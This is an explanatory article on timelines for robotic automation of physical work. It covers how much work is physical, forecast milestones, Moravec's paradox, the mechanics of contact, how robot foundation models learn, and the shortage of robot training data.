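# Timelines for Robotics and the Automation of Physical Labor

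## What a forecast about robots and physical work has to predict

Physical automation is the use of machines for work that requires moving, handling or changing objects, such as laying bricks, picking fruit or changing a hospital bed. Cognitive automation is the use of machines for work that only takes in and produces information, which includes any job a person could do remotely. Artificial intelligence (AI) has so far advanced faster in cognitive work, and many forecasters expect physical automation to come later. How much later depends a good deal on whether a forecast gives the date when robots will be able to do a kind of work or the date when they will be doing most of it. The two dates may be decades apart, even when forecasters agree about the technology.

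### How much work is physical

Official statistics have no category called "physical labor", so any estimate of its size depends on which occupations are included. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) counts 155.5 million jobs in May 2025. The seven mainly manual groups (food service, cleaning and groundskeeping, farming, construction and mining, repair, factory production, and transport and moving goods) account for 53.4 million of these, or 34%. They pay less than average, so they make up only about 24% of wages if every job is treated as full-time. Adding healthcare support and personal care, where much of the work is lifting, washing and feeding people, raises the shares to 42% of jobs and 29% of wages. The figures leave out the self-employed, most farms and private household workers. They also leave out unpaid cooking, cleaning and laundry at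 home, which is a large part of what robot companies hope to automate.

Occupations are a rather crude unit, since a construction supervisor does paperwork and a nurse turns patients over in bed. *Agents, robots, and us*, published by the consultancy McKinsey's Global Institute in November 2025, counts hours instead. It found that activities requiring physical abilities take up about 35% of US work hours, and more than half the working time of about 40% of workers. The institute found the same 35% across ten European countries. A third of all work is therefore a reasonable round number, whether one counts occupations or hours.

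Most physical work is not heavy work. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Requirements Survey*, 6.9% of US workers in 2025 had jobs that required heavy or very heavy strength, which means lifting at least 51 pounds, or lighter loads often. About 64% had sedentary or light jobs. Machines have long been stronger than people, and employers now pay physical workers mostly for their skill in handling things.

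The same survey found that only 14.7% of workers had telework available to them, far below the two-thirds of hours that McKinsey classes as nonphysical. Part of the difference must be due to employers' policies. The rest comes from jobs like teaching a class or guarding a building, which involve little handling of objects but require someone to be there. These jobs don't fit well into either kind of automation, so anyone making a forecast about "all physical jobs" should state whether it includes them.

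### Kinds of robot

The ISO standard *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021) defines a robot as a programmed, powered mechanism with "a degree of autonomy" that moves about, handles things or positions them. This definition covers machines with very different prospects.

Most robots in today's factories are scripted. An engineer programs an arm to weld one joint on a car frame, and the arm repeats the motion thousands of times. This works because the production line delivers every frame to the same spot. *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain's (2026) review for the research organization Epoch AI, covers only autonomous robots, meaning those that perceive their surroundings, make decisions and act without human control. The large majority of industrial robots in use do not meet this definition, so the number of installed robots is poor evidence about autonomy. Amazon, for example, has deployed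 more than a million robotic units, but most have little autonomy.

In teleoperation, a person controls the robot from a distance, either to get the work done or to record training data. The roboticist interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it in months* explains that somebody steers the robot through a task hundreds of times, and engineers then train a model on the recordings. On video, a teleoperated robot can look exactly like an autonomous one. Many products combine teleoperation with autonomy. eWeek's *Weave’s $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help* reports that Isaac 0, a home laundry robot from Weave Robotics, completes most folds by itself, with remote staff stepping in briefly when it gets stuck. The important number for such a robot is the intervention rate, which is how often a person must help or correct it, per hour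 or per task. A robot that needs help once a day saves nearly all of the labor, while one that needs help every few minutes mostly shifts the labor to remote staff.

A general-purpose robot can do many different physical tasks without anyone rebuilding or reprogramming it for each. A robot can be autonomous without being general-purpose. Amazon's Vulcan and Boston Dynamics' Stretch, for example, both do useful work with little human help, but neither could clear a table. Vulcan, a robot arm that picks and stows warehouse goods, can handle a book or a bag of sweets at close to human speed and rarely needs a person's help, but it is fixed in place and works in an area closed to people. Stretch unloads boxes from containers by itself once an employee has brought it there.

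A general-purpose robot need not be a humanoid, a robot of roughly human shape, though public discussion tends to treat the two as the same. The consultancy Bain & Company gives the usual argument for the human shape, which is that people built the world for human bodies, so a humanoid can work in existing buildings without expensive refitting, and one design can serve many uses. This argument is strongest for homes. In industry, Rivière and Denain found that the humanoid is rarely the best form for the job, and machines that mainly travel take the shape that suits the terrain, with wheels for flat floors and four legs for rough ground. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, points out in a column carried by the Arizona Daily Star that two-legged robots tend to fall over, need people to help them up, and are heavy enough to be unsafe to stand near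 while they walk. The ISO vocabulary classifies robots by mechanical structure and intended use, not by likeness to a person. Physical work could become largely automated with few humanoids, and even large humanoid sales would not necessarily mean that humanoids were doing much of the work.

### The ladder of milestones

Dates in robotics forecasts attach to at least seven different events.

| Milestone | What has to be true |
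|---|---|
| Demonstration | A robot has done the task at least once, perhaps with a prepared set-up and after many failed attempts |
| Reliable laboratory performance | The robot succeeds nearly every time under controlled conditions |
| Pilot | The robot does real work for a customer, at a few sites or within tight limits |
| Commercial production use | Customers pay for the work and depend on it routinely |
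| Cost parity | A robot does an hour's worth of human work for the same total cost as a person |
| Widespread use | Robots do a large share of the task across the economy |
| Full replacement | Employers no longer need people for the task at all |

Rivière and Denain grade fourteen tasks on a scale that covers the lower part of this ladder, from early research to production deployment. In their view, the difference between demonstrations and deployment is transfer, a robot's ability to apply a learned skill to new objects, places or tasks. Most demonstrations show a robot that engineers have tuned to one task in one setting, so a viewer who sees it open one lock has no grounds for assuming it can open another. Brooks (2025) makes the same complaint in the subtitle of *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, where he warns that demo videos "are not sufficient".

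The upper milestones are largely economic, and they need not arrive in the order of the table. A mining company may pay more for a robot than for a worker to keep people out of danger, and a start-up may sell its robot's labor at a loss to collect data. In both cases commercial use comes before cost parity. Parity depends on speed as well as price. Rivière and Denain say that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, but that a robot can make up for this by working 20 hours a day. That is true only at the faster end of the range. In 20 hours, a robot three times slower than a person does just under seven hours of human work, and one ten times slower does two.

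Forecasters who seem to disagree are often predicting different milestones, and a single document occasionally contains more than one. Bain & Company expects robots to do a wide range of physical tasks within five years at a cost that rivals or beats human labor, which is a forecast of cost parity. In the same brief, it advises most companies that it is too soon to commit significant capital. These statements are compatible, but read separately they would suggest very different timelines.

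It also matters whether a forecast's date is a lower bound, an upper bound or an expected date. Brooks (2026) marks some of his predictions "no earlier than" a year and others "by" a year. In 2018 he predicted that no robot would be able to help elderly people with several different physical tasks before 2028. That prediction will still have been right if such a robot first appears in 2060, so it is a misreading to quote 2028 as the expected date.

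### Two dates for one task

Laundry folding shows how far apart milestones can be. In 2022 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology gave a good demonstration of a two-armed robot that could fold a T-shirt or a towel. Michigan Public (2022) described how the robot scanned the item, lifted it, put it back down, flattened it and then folded it.

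By February 2026, Rivière and Denain rated basic laundry folding as validated in the laboratory. The robotics company Physical Intelligence reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans. If each fold succeeds 95% of the time and failures are independent, the chance of folding a basket of 30 items without a failure is 0.95^30, or about 21%. At 99% per item, it is 74%. A household might tolerate a badly folded shirt, but a robot that jams or drops things once per load still needs somebody nearby.

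Folding simple, uniform items had already moved further up the ladder. Robots from Dyna Robotics, a start-up founded in 2024, folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed a quality check. That is only about 220 towels per client per day. In a separate test, a Dyna robot folded about 850 napkins in 24 hours with no human help, reportedly at 60% of a person's speed. The robot therefore took about 100 seconds per napkin, which implies that a person would take about a minute. That seems slow unless the fold was elaborate. A reporter for heise online (2026) watched a Dyna robot at a trade show make up to five attempts to catch the corner of a garment.

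Homes are harder because the laundry is mixed and nobody has arranged the room for the robot. Weave's Isaac 0 was on sale for home use by early 2026, with people helping it remotely. New Atlas (2026) reported in mid-2026 that a successor, Isaac 1, also tidies living rooms and makes beds.

A usable forecast has to name the task, the setting and the milestone. Suppose one forecaster predicted laundry-folding robots for 2026 and another for 2036. The 2026 forecast is correct if it means that businesses pay for robots to fold their towels. The 2036 forecast may also prove correct if it means that most households have a machine that empties the dryer and folds whatever is inside, without remote staff and at a price people will pay. The two forecasters could hold identical views about every existing robot. Someone with a looser definition could say that both dates were too late, since conventional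 machinery was folding flat linen before any of these robots existed. CINET's *Robotic arms for the Laundromat Industry* notes that the new arms work alongside feeders and folding lines that commercial laundries already use.

### The chain of delays

Before robots do most of some kind of work, four things have to happen, and each takes time. Robots must become capable of the work, which requires both the skill, usually learned from training data, and a body that can carry it out. Manufacturers must produce them in large numbers. The cost of a robot's work must fall far enough that buyers gain from switching. Finally, firms and households must adopt the robots, which involves buying them, reorganizing around them, and satisfying regulators and insurers.

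The total wait depends on whether these delays run one after another or at the same time. Suppose, for illustration, that capability takes 5 years, production 6, cost reduction 4 and adoption 10. If each had to wait for the one before, the total would be 25 years. If all four could start today, the total would be 10 years, the length of the longest delay. Halving the capability delay through faster AI progress would shorten the total by two and a half years in the sequential case but not at all in the parallel case, because adoption would still take 10 years.

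Only some of these steps have to happen in order. A company can build a robot factory before its software is ready, though it risks producing thousands of robots with the wrong bodies for the work. Adoption can begin in warehouses while homes remain out of reach. Other industries have already made some components cheaper. Brooks observes that smartphones made cameras and motion sensors cheap, electric scooters did the same for strong motors and battery cells, and a $3 chip from a household appliance now outperforms the main processor of a robot from 15 years ago. But costs that fall with accumulated production cannot fall until somebody has produced the robots, and an employer cannot learn to run a site around a machine that nobody can yet supply. McKinsey Global Institute lists policy, labor costs, implementation expenses and development time among the constraints on adoption, and notes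 that industrial robots took decades to spread. Robots at work also generate data that can improve their skills, which gives an advantage to whoever can deploy early.

Cognitive automation requires fewer steps between capability and use. Once a model can do an accountant's work, its owner can run another copy on any spare computer, whereas every additional robot needs its own motors, gears and battery. Physical automation would probably lag for this reason alone, even if both capabilities had arrived together. Physical capability is also behind. McKinsey Global Institute estimated in 2025 that existing technology could in principle automate about two-thirds of nonphysical work hours in the US (44 of the 65 percentage points they make up of all hours), but only about 37% of physical work hours (13 of 35 points). The estimate includes technology demonstrated only in a laboratory, so it measures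 an early stage of automation and is little help in predicting when anyone will use the technology.

The length of the gap determines how long office workers face competition from machines that electricians and nurses largely do not. McKinsey already finds rising demand for both electrical and nursing skills in job advertisements. The gap also determines how long AI depends on people for physical work, since a system that can design a factory still needs people to pour the foundations and repair the machines. It therefore bears on whether AI could, before robots are ready, change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Part of the gap comes from the extra links in the chain, and the rest comes from what roboticists call Moravec's paradox, the observation that much of what people do without thinking, such as picking up a cup, is harder for machines than what people find difficult.

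## Why handling objects has proved harder than reasoning

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the paradox its best-known wording in *Mind Children* (1988), where he wrote that it was fairly easy to get computers to perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility.

Moravec (1991) recalled in *The Universal Robot* that by 1965 computers could prove theorems, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. Researchers at MIT and Stanford then attached cameras and robot arms to their computers, and the results surprised the field in the early 1970s. The reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. Moravec estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times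 more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas such as chess, and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving in the real world.

Several explanations are on offer. They matter to a forecaster because each implies that something different has to change before robots catch up.

### Evolution

Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has had far longer to refine seeing and moving than abstract thought. Our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. We overlook how good we are at the older skills because everyone has them.

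A skill's evolutionary age does not fully explain how hard it is to automate. Machines mastered reasoning before movement, which fits the idea that older skills are harder, but handling objects has been harder to automate than seeing or walking, even though human-level skill with the hands is much younger. Animals have seen and walked for hundreds of millions of years, while the survey *Toward Robotic Manipulation* (Mason, 2018) dates the beginnings of human-level hand skill to about three million years ago, when our ancestors started to throw accurately and make stone tools.

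*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) offers a better version of the paradox, in which a skill must be old and have strongly affected survival and reproduction to be hard to automate. Basic communication is old, but being good at it helps little when everyone else is bad at it, and computers now communicate far faster than people. Erdil also argues that the human genome is too small to store the skills themselves. It holds about 400 megabytes, while the brain has about 100 trillion connections, which would take 100 terabytes to store at one byte each. Evolution must instead have supplied a very efficient way of learning, which each child uses to learn to handle things. Engineers would need to match that learning method, which sounds more achievable than reproducing a billion years of experience.

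In December 2024 Erdil used this reasoning to predict that AI would automate software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics and science before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. His prediction about mathematics has held up. On November 20, 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the AI model Claude, as Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Robots were still unreliable at housework. This supports the theory only modestly, because AI was already better at mathematics than at plumbing when Erdil wrote.

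### Computing power

Moravec also thought that perception and movement needed more computation than reasoning. He extrapolated from the circuitry of the retina that matching a whole brain would take ten trillion operations per second, a figure he later raised to 100 trillion. On this view, robots should improve as hardware does. According to Moravec's *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), his doctoral adviser, John McCarthy, believed instead that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs.

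Computing power was once an obstacle, but it can't be the main one today. Erdil estimates that the brain performs 10^14 to 10^16 operations per second, which is similar to a single H100, a chip widely used for AI. Moravec expected the first "universal robots" between 2000 and 2010 and thought they could handle most objects with only a billion operations per second, which any recent phone exceeds many times over.

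### Skills without words

People cannot explain how they use their hands. Mason describes a conscious "thinker" that chooses a chess move and an unconscious "doer" that moves the piece. The thinker cannot observe how the doer works, so moving the piece seems simple. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) compares programming a robot to teaching the violin by verbal instruction, which gives the student little more than a starting point.

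If this is the obstacle, hand-written rules should fail and learning from practice should work. Walking robots and computer vision fit that pattern, since both improved greatly once engineers stopped writing the rules themselves. An experiment in which Anthropic connected language models to robots also fits. The models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints directly, but they completed real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a controller that could already move the robot. This explanation doesn't show why robots' hands still lag now that robots can learn.

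### Missing data

One explanation is that robots have too little data to learn from. People have written down a great deal of reasoning, but not the arm movements needed to scrub a pan. Lambert (2023) points out in *Can robotics take off like GenAI?* that robotics datasets mostly have to be built, whereas text can be collected from the web. Physical Intelligence attributes the whole difficulty to a shortage of data, which implies that robots should become skilled at any physical task for which there is enough data.

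The company's own experiment gives this some support. The company adapted a robot foundation model, a large neural network pretrained on broad data, to household challenges such as using a key and making a peanut butter sandwich. Most tasks needed less than nine hours of new data. The robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average. A model without the robot pretraining, adapted in the same way, succeeded at none of the tasks. Broad robot data clearly helps, but a robot that fails half the time is far from useful, and the experiment can't show that more data would fix the remaining failures.

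Several roboticists doubt that more of the same training data would be enough to teach robots to handle objects. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026), Scott Kuindersma, formerly of Boston Dynamics, says that videos and human demonstrations lack many of the signals a robot needs to control force intelligently. Carolina Parada, who heads robotics at Google DeepMind, thinks that even an internet-sized collection of position data would probably not be enough on its own.

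### Expensive mistakes

Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs a day after the announcement. A failed attempt at such a proof uses some computing time, and then the model can try again. A robot that drops and breaks a glass needs another glass to try again, and someone has to clean up. Experiments with robots are also expensive. A contributor to *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics*, a thread on the Open Robotics forum, puts the starting cost of a useful two-legged robot at perhaps $100,000.

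If robots lag because their errors do more harm, AI should advance fastest wherever it can fail often without much harm and a machine can grade its attempts, in both physical and cognitive work. This explains more of the record than the other accounts do, including why AI has advanced more slowly in some cognitive work, such as legal argument, where nobody can instantly grade millions of attempts. It also suggests letting robots fail in simulation, which has so far worked better for some skills than for others. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a success rate of 89.4% on RLBench, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, against 12% on real household tasks. The tasks differ, so simulation accounts for only part of the gap.

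### The physics of contact

A small error in position has little effect when a robot moves through open space, but it can completely change the outcome when the robot makes contact with an object. If a robot crossing a living room drifts 10 cm to the left of its intended path, its cameras detect the error and its next few steps correct it. But if the robot reaches for a glass 7 cm wide with a gripper that opens to 10 cm, each finger clears the glass by only 1.5 cm, even with perfect aim. An error of 2 cm drives a finger into the glass, and an error of 10 cm makes the gripper close on air or knock the glass over.

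A robot must apply the right force as well as reach the right place. The force it needs depends on weight and friction, which a camera does not measure. Two fingers hold a glass by friction, which requires 2μN ≥ mg, where N is the force from each finger, μ is the coefficient of friction and mg is the glass's weight. A 0.3 kg glass weighs about 3 newtons, so if μ is 0.5, each finger must press with at least 3 newtons. If the glass is wet and μ falls to 0.2, the minimum is over 7 newtons, which might crush a flimsy plastic cup of the same weight.

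The stiffer a robot arm is, the more force a small position error produces. An arm that holds its position like a spring pushes with a force F = kx, where k is its stiffness and x is its distance from its target position. If the target is 5 mm below a tabletop, an arm with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per meter presses on the table with 50 newtons. At 200 newtons per meter it presses with only 1 newton, but it also gives way to any slight push. Mason's example is a robot writing on a blackboard. If the board is slightly closer than expected, the chalk breaks, and if it is slightly farther away, the robot writes in the air.

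For more than 40 years, roboticists have solved this by programming the arm to be soft in the direction of the board and stiff along its surface. But this takes detailed knowledge of the robot, the surroundings and the task. The method works well in a factory but has been very hard to generalize to a kitchen, where there are objects the robot has never handled.

A robot's hand blocks the camera's view just before contact, when the robot most needs to see, and touch sensing is not yet good enough to replace vision. Some parts fit together with less clearance than the robot's error in seeing or positioning them, so it has to guide them in by touch, and friction can jam a peg even in a loose hole. Soft objects are harder still; shoelaces, for example, have no single correct position for a robot to aim for.

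People constantly use contact to move objects without grasping them. Mason analyzed, frame by frame, 14 seconds of a cooking show in which Julia Child cuts up a potato. She moves more than 40 objects, counting the slices, but grasps only the knife and pushes everything else. A robot that had to pick up and put down each slice would take much longer.

### Why robots learned to walk first

Walking also involves contact, and Mason notes that it can be described as manipulating the Earth. But the ground is unusually easy to work with because it is heavy, usually rigid, and stays put when a foot pushes on it. Engineers also know their robot's body in detail, so they can simulate walking well enough for a neural network to learn from many simulated falls. Training hands the same way would require a simulator to model the shape, weight, friction and softness of everything the robot might touch.

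Simulated training has produced dramatic results. In 2015 the most advanced humanoids fell over constantly. By June 2026 humanoids could run marathons but were still far from doing many different jobs on command, according to TechCentral.ie's *Robots can pour cocktails and run marathons* (2026). Better motors also helped. Sangbae Kim of MIT told Quanta Magazine that robots with conventional motors broke when a learned controller made mistakes, while his springier ones survived.

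Robots are better at moving than at handling objects, but movement is not a solved problem either. Quanta Magazine asked Kuindersma and Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics whether their companies' leading humanoids could manage any staircase or doorway, and neither would say that they reliably could. Unlike doors, stairs require no handling. Self-driving cars, which try to avoid touching anything except the road, are already in service, but Waymo began testing its cars on public roads more than 15 years ago.

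### Whether the paradox is a law

In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (January 2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that nobody has tested the paradox on a representative sample of tasks. Many tasks, such as tic-tac-toe, are easy for both people and machines, and many others, such as predicting stock prices, are hard for both. AI researchers find neither group interesting, so they take their examples from the tasks on which people and machines differ. If 100 tasks were divided equally among the four possible combinations of easy and hard, difficulty for people and difficulty for machines would be uncorrelated, but the 50 tasks on which people and machines differ would show a perfect negative correlation.

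This is a strong objection to the popular version of the paradox, that whatever is easy for people is hard for machines, but a weaker one to Moravec's narrower claim about perception and movement. An earlier essay, *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*, made a similar criticism. One commenter replied that each kind of skill may have its own scale of difficulty, and that people might be near the top of the scale for recognizing objects and near the bottom for manipulating symbols. Vision problems that are harder for people would then be harder for machines too, but a machine could beat everyone at algebra long before it could match a toddler's eyesight.

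Forecasters can also use McKinsey's estimate that existing technology could automate a much larger share of nonphysical than of physical work. The estimate covers tasks that employers pay for, so it doesn't depend on what AI researchers find interesting. It supports the view that physical work tends to be harder to automate, with many exceptions in both directions.

Narayanan also doubts that reasoning is easy for machines. He argues that AI does well in closed domains with fixed rules, such as chess, and poorly in open ones, such as law. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits his claim about closed domains, because Lean has fixed rules and checks every proof correctly. The proof is harder to reconcile with his view that superhuman AI reasoning is a myth, since mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for more than 160 years.

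### What follows for dates

The paradox gives forecasters some reason to expect cognitive automation before physical automation, but they can't use it to work out how many years will separate the two. In 1988, Moravec expected machines to match people in perception, physical action and reasoning within forty years. His interim dates for household robots that could cook and clean have already passed, and they were too early. Benjie Holson, the roboticist who devised the challenges that Physical Intelligence attempted, was too pessimistic. He expected them to take years, but Scientific American reported that the company had completed 11 of the 15 within months, though only as demonstrations.

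Computer vision shows that progress on a hard problem can come suddenly. It was a standard example of the paradox until object recognition improved abruptly around 2012. The main scientific ideas had existed since the 1980s, but researchers had lacked the chips to run them. Narayanan therefore calls it "false comfort" to assume that robotics cannot have a sudden breakthrough too.

How soon robots might handle objects well depends on which explanation is right. If they mainly lack accurate simulations of contact, better physics software could help every robot at once. If they mainly lack information about force, companies that record only video may be collecting the wrong data. If they mainly lack examples, the date depends on how quickly people can produce them, which forecasters can at least measure.

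## How robots learn, and the shortage of training data

Most robot foundation models today are vision-language-action models (VLAs). Engineers start with a vision-language model, a network that has learned from the web to describe pictures and answer questions about them. They then train it on recordings of robots until it can produce movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces the idea to RT-2, a 2023 Google DeepMind model.

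### From camera image to movement

Suppose somebody tells a two-armed robot to put a mug in the sink. The model receives the latest camera images, the instruction and the current position of each joint. Its vision-language part converts the images and words into a long list of numbers that represents the scene and the request. An action module then turns that list into a chunk, a short sequence of motor commands. The robot carries out the chunk, takes new pictures and repeats the process until the mug is in the sink. In notation, the model learns a probability distribution

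π(A | I, ℓ, q), where A = (a₁, a₂, …, a_H).

Here I stands for the images, ℓ for the instruction, q for the joint positions and A for a chunk of H commands.

The model learns a distribution over movements because a task usually has more than one good solution. If half the demonstrators reach around a bottle on the left and half on the right, a model that predicted the average would drive the arm into the bottle. Many recent models use flow matching, which starts from random numbers and adjusts them in several steps until they form one consistent movement.

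Producing commands in chunks helps because large networks are slow. RT-2, which wrote each movement as text, could make only one to three decisions per second, while smooth control takes tens of commands per second. NVIDIA's GR00T N1 computes 16 commands in about 64 milliseconds, and the robot takes 133 milliseconds to carry them out at 120 commands per second, so the model can compute the next chunk while the current one runs. Most VLAs receive input only from the present moment, so they have no record of which cupboards they have already opened.

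Pretraining on web data teaches a model what a mug looks like but not how to pick one up. When Physical Intelligence removed parts of the training data for its model π0.5, it found that web data helped mainly with objects missing from the robot data and had no statistically significant effect on overall success. Data from other robots and other places mattered much more in unfamiliar homes. Robot models therefore still need data about movement, despite the huge supply of text and pictures used to train language models.

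### Copying people, then practicing

Robots usually learn movement through imitation learning. A person controls a robot by teleoperation, and training then adjusts the network until its commands match the person's.

The weakness of this method is that errors compound. A small mistake puts the robot in a position that no demonstrator recorded, so its next command is worse. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives the standard result that if the robot errs with probability ε at each step, the extra error over a task of T steps can grow as T²ε, so doubling the length of the task can quadruple the error. If an expert also shows the robot what to do in the situations it gets into, and its mistakes are recoverable, the error grows roughly in proportion to T. In practice, a person takes over when the robot is about to fail, and the recording is used to teach the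 robot how to recover.

Reinforcement learning lets a robot improve from its own attempts. In RECAP, a method from Physical Intelligence, one network estimates how well an attempt is going. Comparing each action's result with that estimate shows whether the action went better or worse than expected. The robot's model learns to distinguish the better actions from the worse ones, so engineers can set it to produce the better ones. Physical Intelligence used RECAP on laundry folding, espresso making and box assembly. According to Kadam and Parsa, it more than doubled the work done per hour on the hardest of these tasks and roughly halved the failure rate.

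Practice takes up robots' time, but several robots can learn faster by pooling their experience. *Physical AI* describes an experiment in which one robot needed about 174 minutes to reach 80% success, while four robots sending their experience to a shared model needed 72.

### Models that predict video

A newer design, the world-action model, starts from a video generator instead of a vision-language model. As *VLANeXt Family* (2026) explains, the network learns to predict both the robot's actions and what its cameras will see next. Video is an appealing starting point because it shows how things fall, fold and slide, which captions seldom mention.

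NVIDIA's *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) reports that its model DreamZero did more than twice as well as leading VLAs on new tasks and in new environments, and that it adapted to an unfamiliar robot with 30 minutes of data. However, DreamZero needs more computation. It has 14 billion parameters, compared with 3 to 7 billion for most recent VLAs, and NVIDIA had to optimize it heavily to reach seven updates per second.

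The advantage may shrink as data grows. At an industry panel covered by the Chinese outlet Huxiu in *具身智能数据竞争转向效率* (2026), the robotics company Spirit AI said that the two designs performed about equally well in its experiments once there was enough data. This was not a published result, but it suggests that the choice of design may affect timelines less than the supply of data does.

### The 100,000-year gap

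Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, made the best-known estimate of the shortage in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), a version of his editorial in the journal Science Robotics. He estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of teleoperated robot data at the time held about one year of data. He wrote that at that rate of collection, a general-purpose robot trained on as much data as ChatGPT would be 100,000 years away.

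A rough check gives a similar figure. Potter says in *How to Train Your Robot* (2026) that the biggest AI models train on tens of trillions of tokens, or pieces of words. Twenty trillion tokens are about 15 trillion words, which would take 114,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break.

Training sets are much larger now than when Goldberg wrote. The table converts their sizes to years of nonstop recording. The figures in the first two rows come from Kadam and Parsa. The rest come from Xiaomi (2026), Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* and its later announcement of GEN-1, and, for NVIDIA, O'Shei's *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (2026).

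| Training data | Hours | Years | Source of the movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, Physical Intelligence (2024) | 10,000 | 1.1 | Robots |
| LingBot-VLA (January 2026) | 20,000 | 2.3 | Teleoperated robots |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1, pretraining (July 2026) | 100,000 | 11 | People using handheld grippers |
| GEN-0, Generalist AI (November 2025) | 270,000 | 31 | People wearing recording devices |
| GEN-1, Generalist AI (April 2026) | 500,000 | 57 | People wearing recording devices |
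| NVIDIA's internal collection (November 2026) | 1,000,000 | 114 | People with head cameras and hand tracking |
| Goldberg's target | 876,000,000 | 100,000 | |

If NVIDIA's million hours count, the gap has fallen from 100,000-fold to about 880-fold. But Goldberg was counting video paired with a robot's own motor commands, and the biggest collections contain none. Generalist described GEN-0's data at its announcement as "real-world manipulation trajectories" from thousands of devices and robots, but later said that the pretraining data for GEN-0 and GEN-1 included no robot data. If only data from teleoperated robots counts, 20,000 hours still leaves a gap of more than 40,000-fold.

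### What it would take to close the gap

A teleoperated robot that records for 16 hours a day, 350 days a year, produces 5,600 hours of data a year. At that rate, producing 876 million hours in one year would take about 156,000 robots, while 10,000 robots would need almost 16 years. If each operator works 2,000 hours a year, the recording would take 438,000 person-years, or $17.5 billion in wages at $20 an hour. The 156,000 robots would cost only about $3 billion, since a two-armed research system costs around $20,000. The AI industry could afford this, but hiring and managing nearly half a million operators would be very hard.

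The growth rate of data collection matters more than the current rate. In November 2025 Generalist was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that rate, it would take almost 1,700 years to reach the target, but if it doubled its yearly output every year, it would take about 11. The largest collection in the table grew almost fourfold in the year to November 2026, and about five more years at that pace would be enough. A trend based on two companies' figures is weak evidence, but it shows how quickly "100,000 years" can become misleading.

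It is also unclear whether robots need as much data as language models. At the panel that 虎嗅网 covered, Peng Pai of the robotics company COWAROBOT said that targets such as a million hours are mostly conversions from language models' token counts, which nobody can yet confirm or refute. He said that 100 km of driving on an empty road at noon may teach a model almost nothing, and contrasted it with a single plastic bag at a busy market crossing. People need far less data than Goldberg's target, since a 20-year-old has been awake for only about 117,000 hours. GEN-1 has already had more than four times that many hours but is not four times as dexterous as a 20-year-old, so either its hours are less informative than a person's or it learns less from each.

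### Four sources of data

No source of training data is at once cheap, plentiful and complete. The costs and volumes in the table come mainly from *Physical AI* and Goldberg. The price of human video is an unnamed industry expert's estimate, reported in EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits*. Most of that price is for preparing the footage rather than filming it.

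| Source | Cost | Volume | What it fails to capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | A robot and an operator for every hour | Tens of thousands of hours in the largest sets | A person's natural speed and feel, because operators get little force feedback |
| Simulation | Close to nothing per attempt once the scenes exist | For GR00T N1, the equivalent of 6,500 hours in 11 hours of computing | Exact friction, bending and contact |
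| Human video | 600 to 800 yuan per usable hour | One million hours at NVIDIA | Robot commands, forces and the limits of a robot's joints |
| Deployed fleets | Low, because customers pay for the work | 22 years' worth at the warehouse robotics company Ambi Robotics | Any task that robots cannot yet do for a customer |

Simulated data reduces the amount of real data a robot needs but does not eliminate the need for it. In one study, nearly 1,600 simulated examples were as useful as 200 real ones, though the simulation closely matched the real set-up in all four tasks. Another team trained a robot to push objects across a table. Simulated data raised its success rate two- to sevenfold when real data was scarce, but the gains leveled off unless the team also collected more real data.

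In the EgoMimic project, a person wearing a camera produced about 1,400 demonstrations per hour, compared with 135 by teleoperation, and an extra hour of human data improved the robot more than an extra hour of robot data. The designers built the robot to resemble a person and gave both the same sensors, so the result won't apply to every gripper. O'Shei points out that tracking the hands, as NVIDIA does, makes it feasible to map human movements onto different robots. Hand tracking still doesn't capture touch or joint forces.

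People can also record demonstrations for robots with handheld grippers, which cost a few hundred dollars. The grippers have the same fingers that the robot will use, so their movements transfer directly. Three people using them recorded 1,400 demonstrations in 30 places in 12 person-hours. But the recordings lack the motion of the robot's arm, and engineers must check that the robot can reach where the person reached. Xiaomi pretrained on this kind of data and then added 7,200 hours from robots in real homes.

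### When working robots supply the data

Robots gather data as they work, and training on that data can make them good enough to do more work, which produces more data. Roboticists call this loop a data flywheel. The robots send back their recordings, and engineers keep the informative parts, such as failures and moments when a person took over. The engineers then retrain the model and install the new version only if it beats the old one in tests that were not part of the training.

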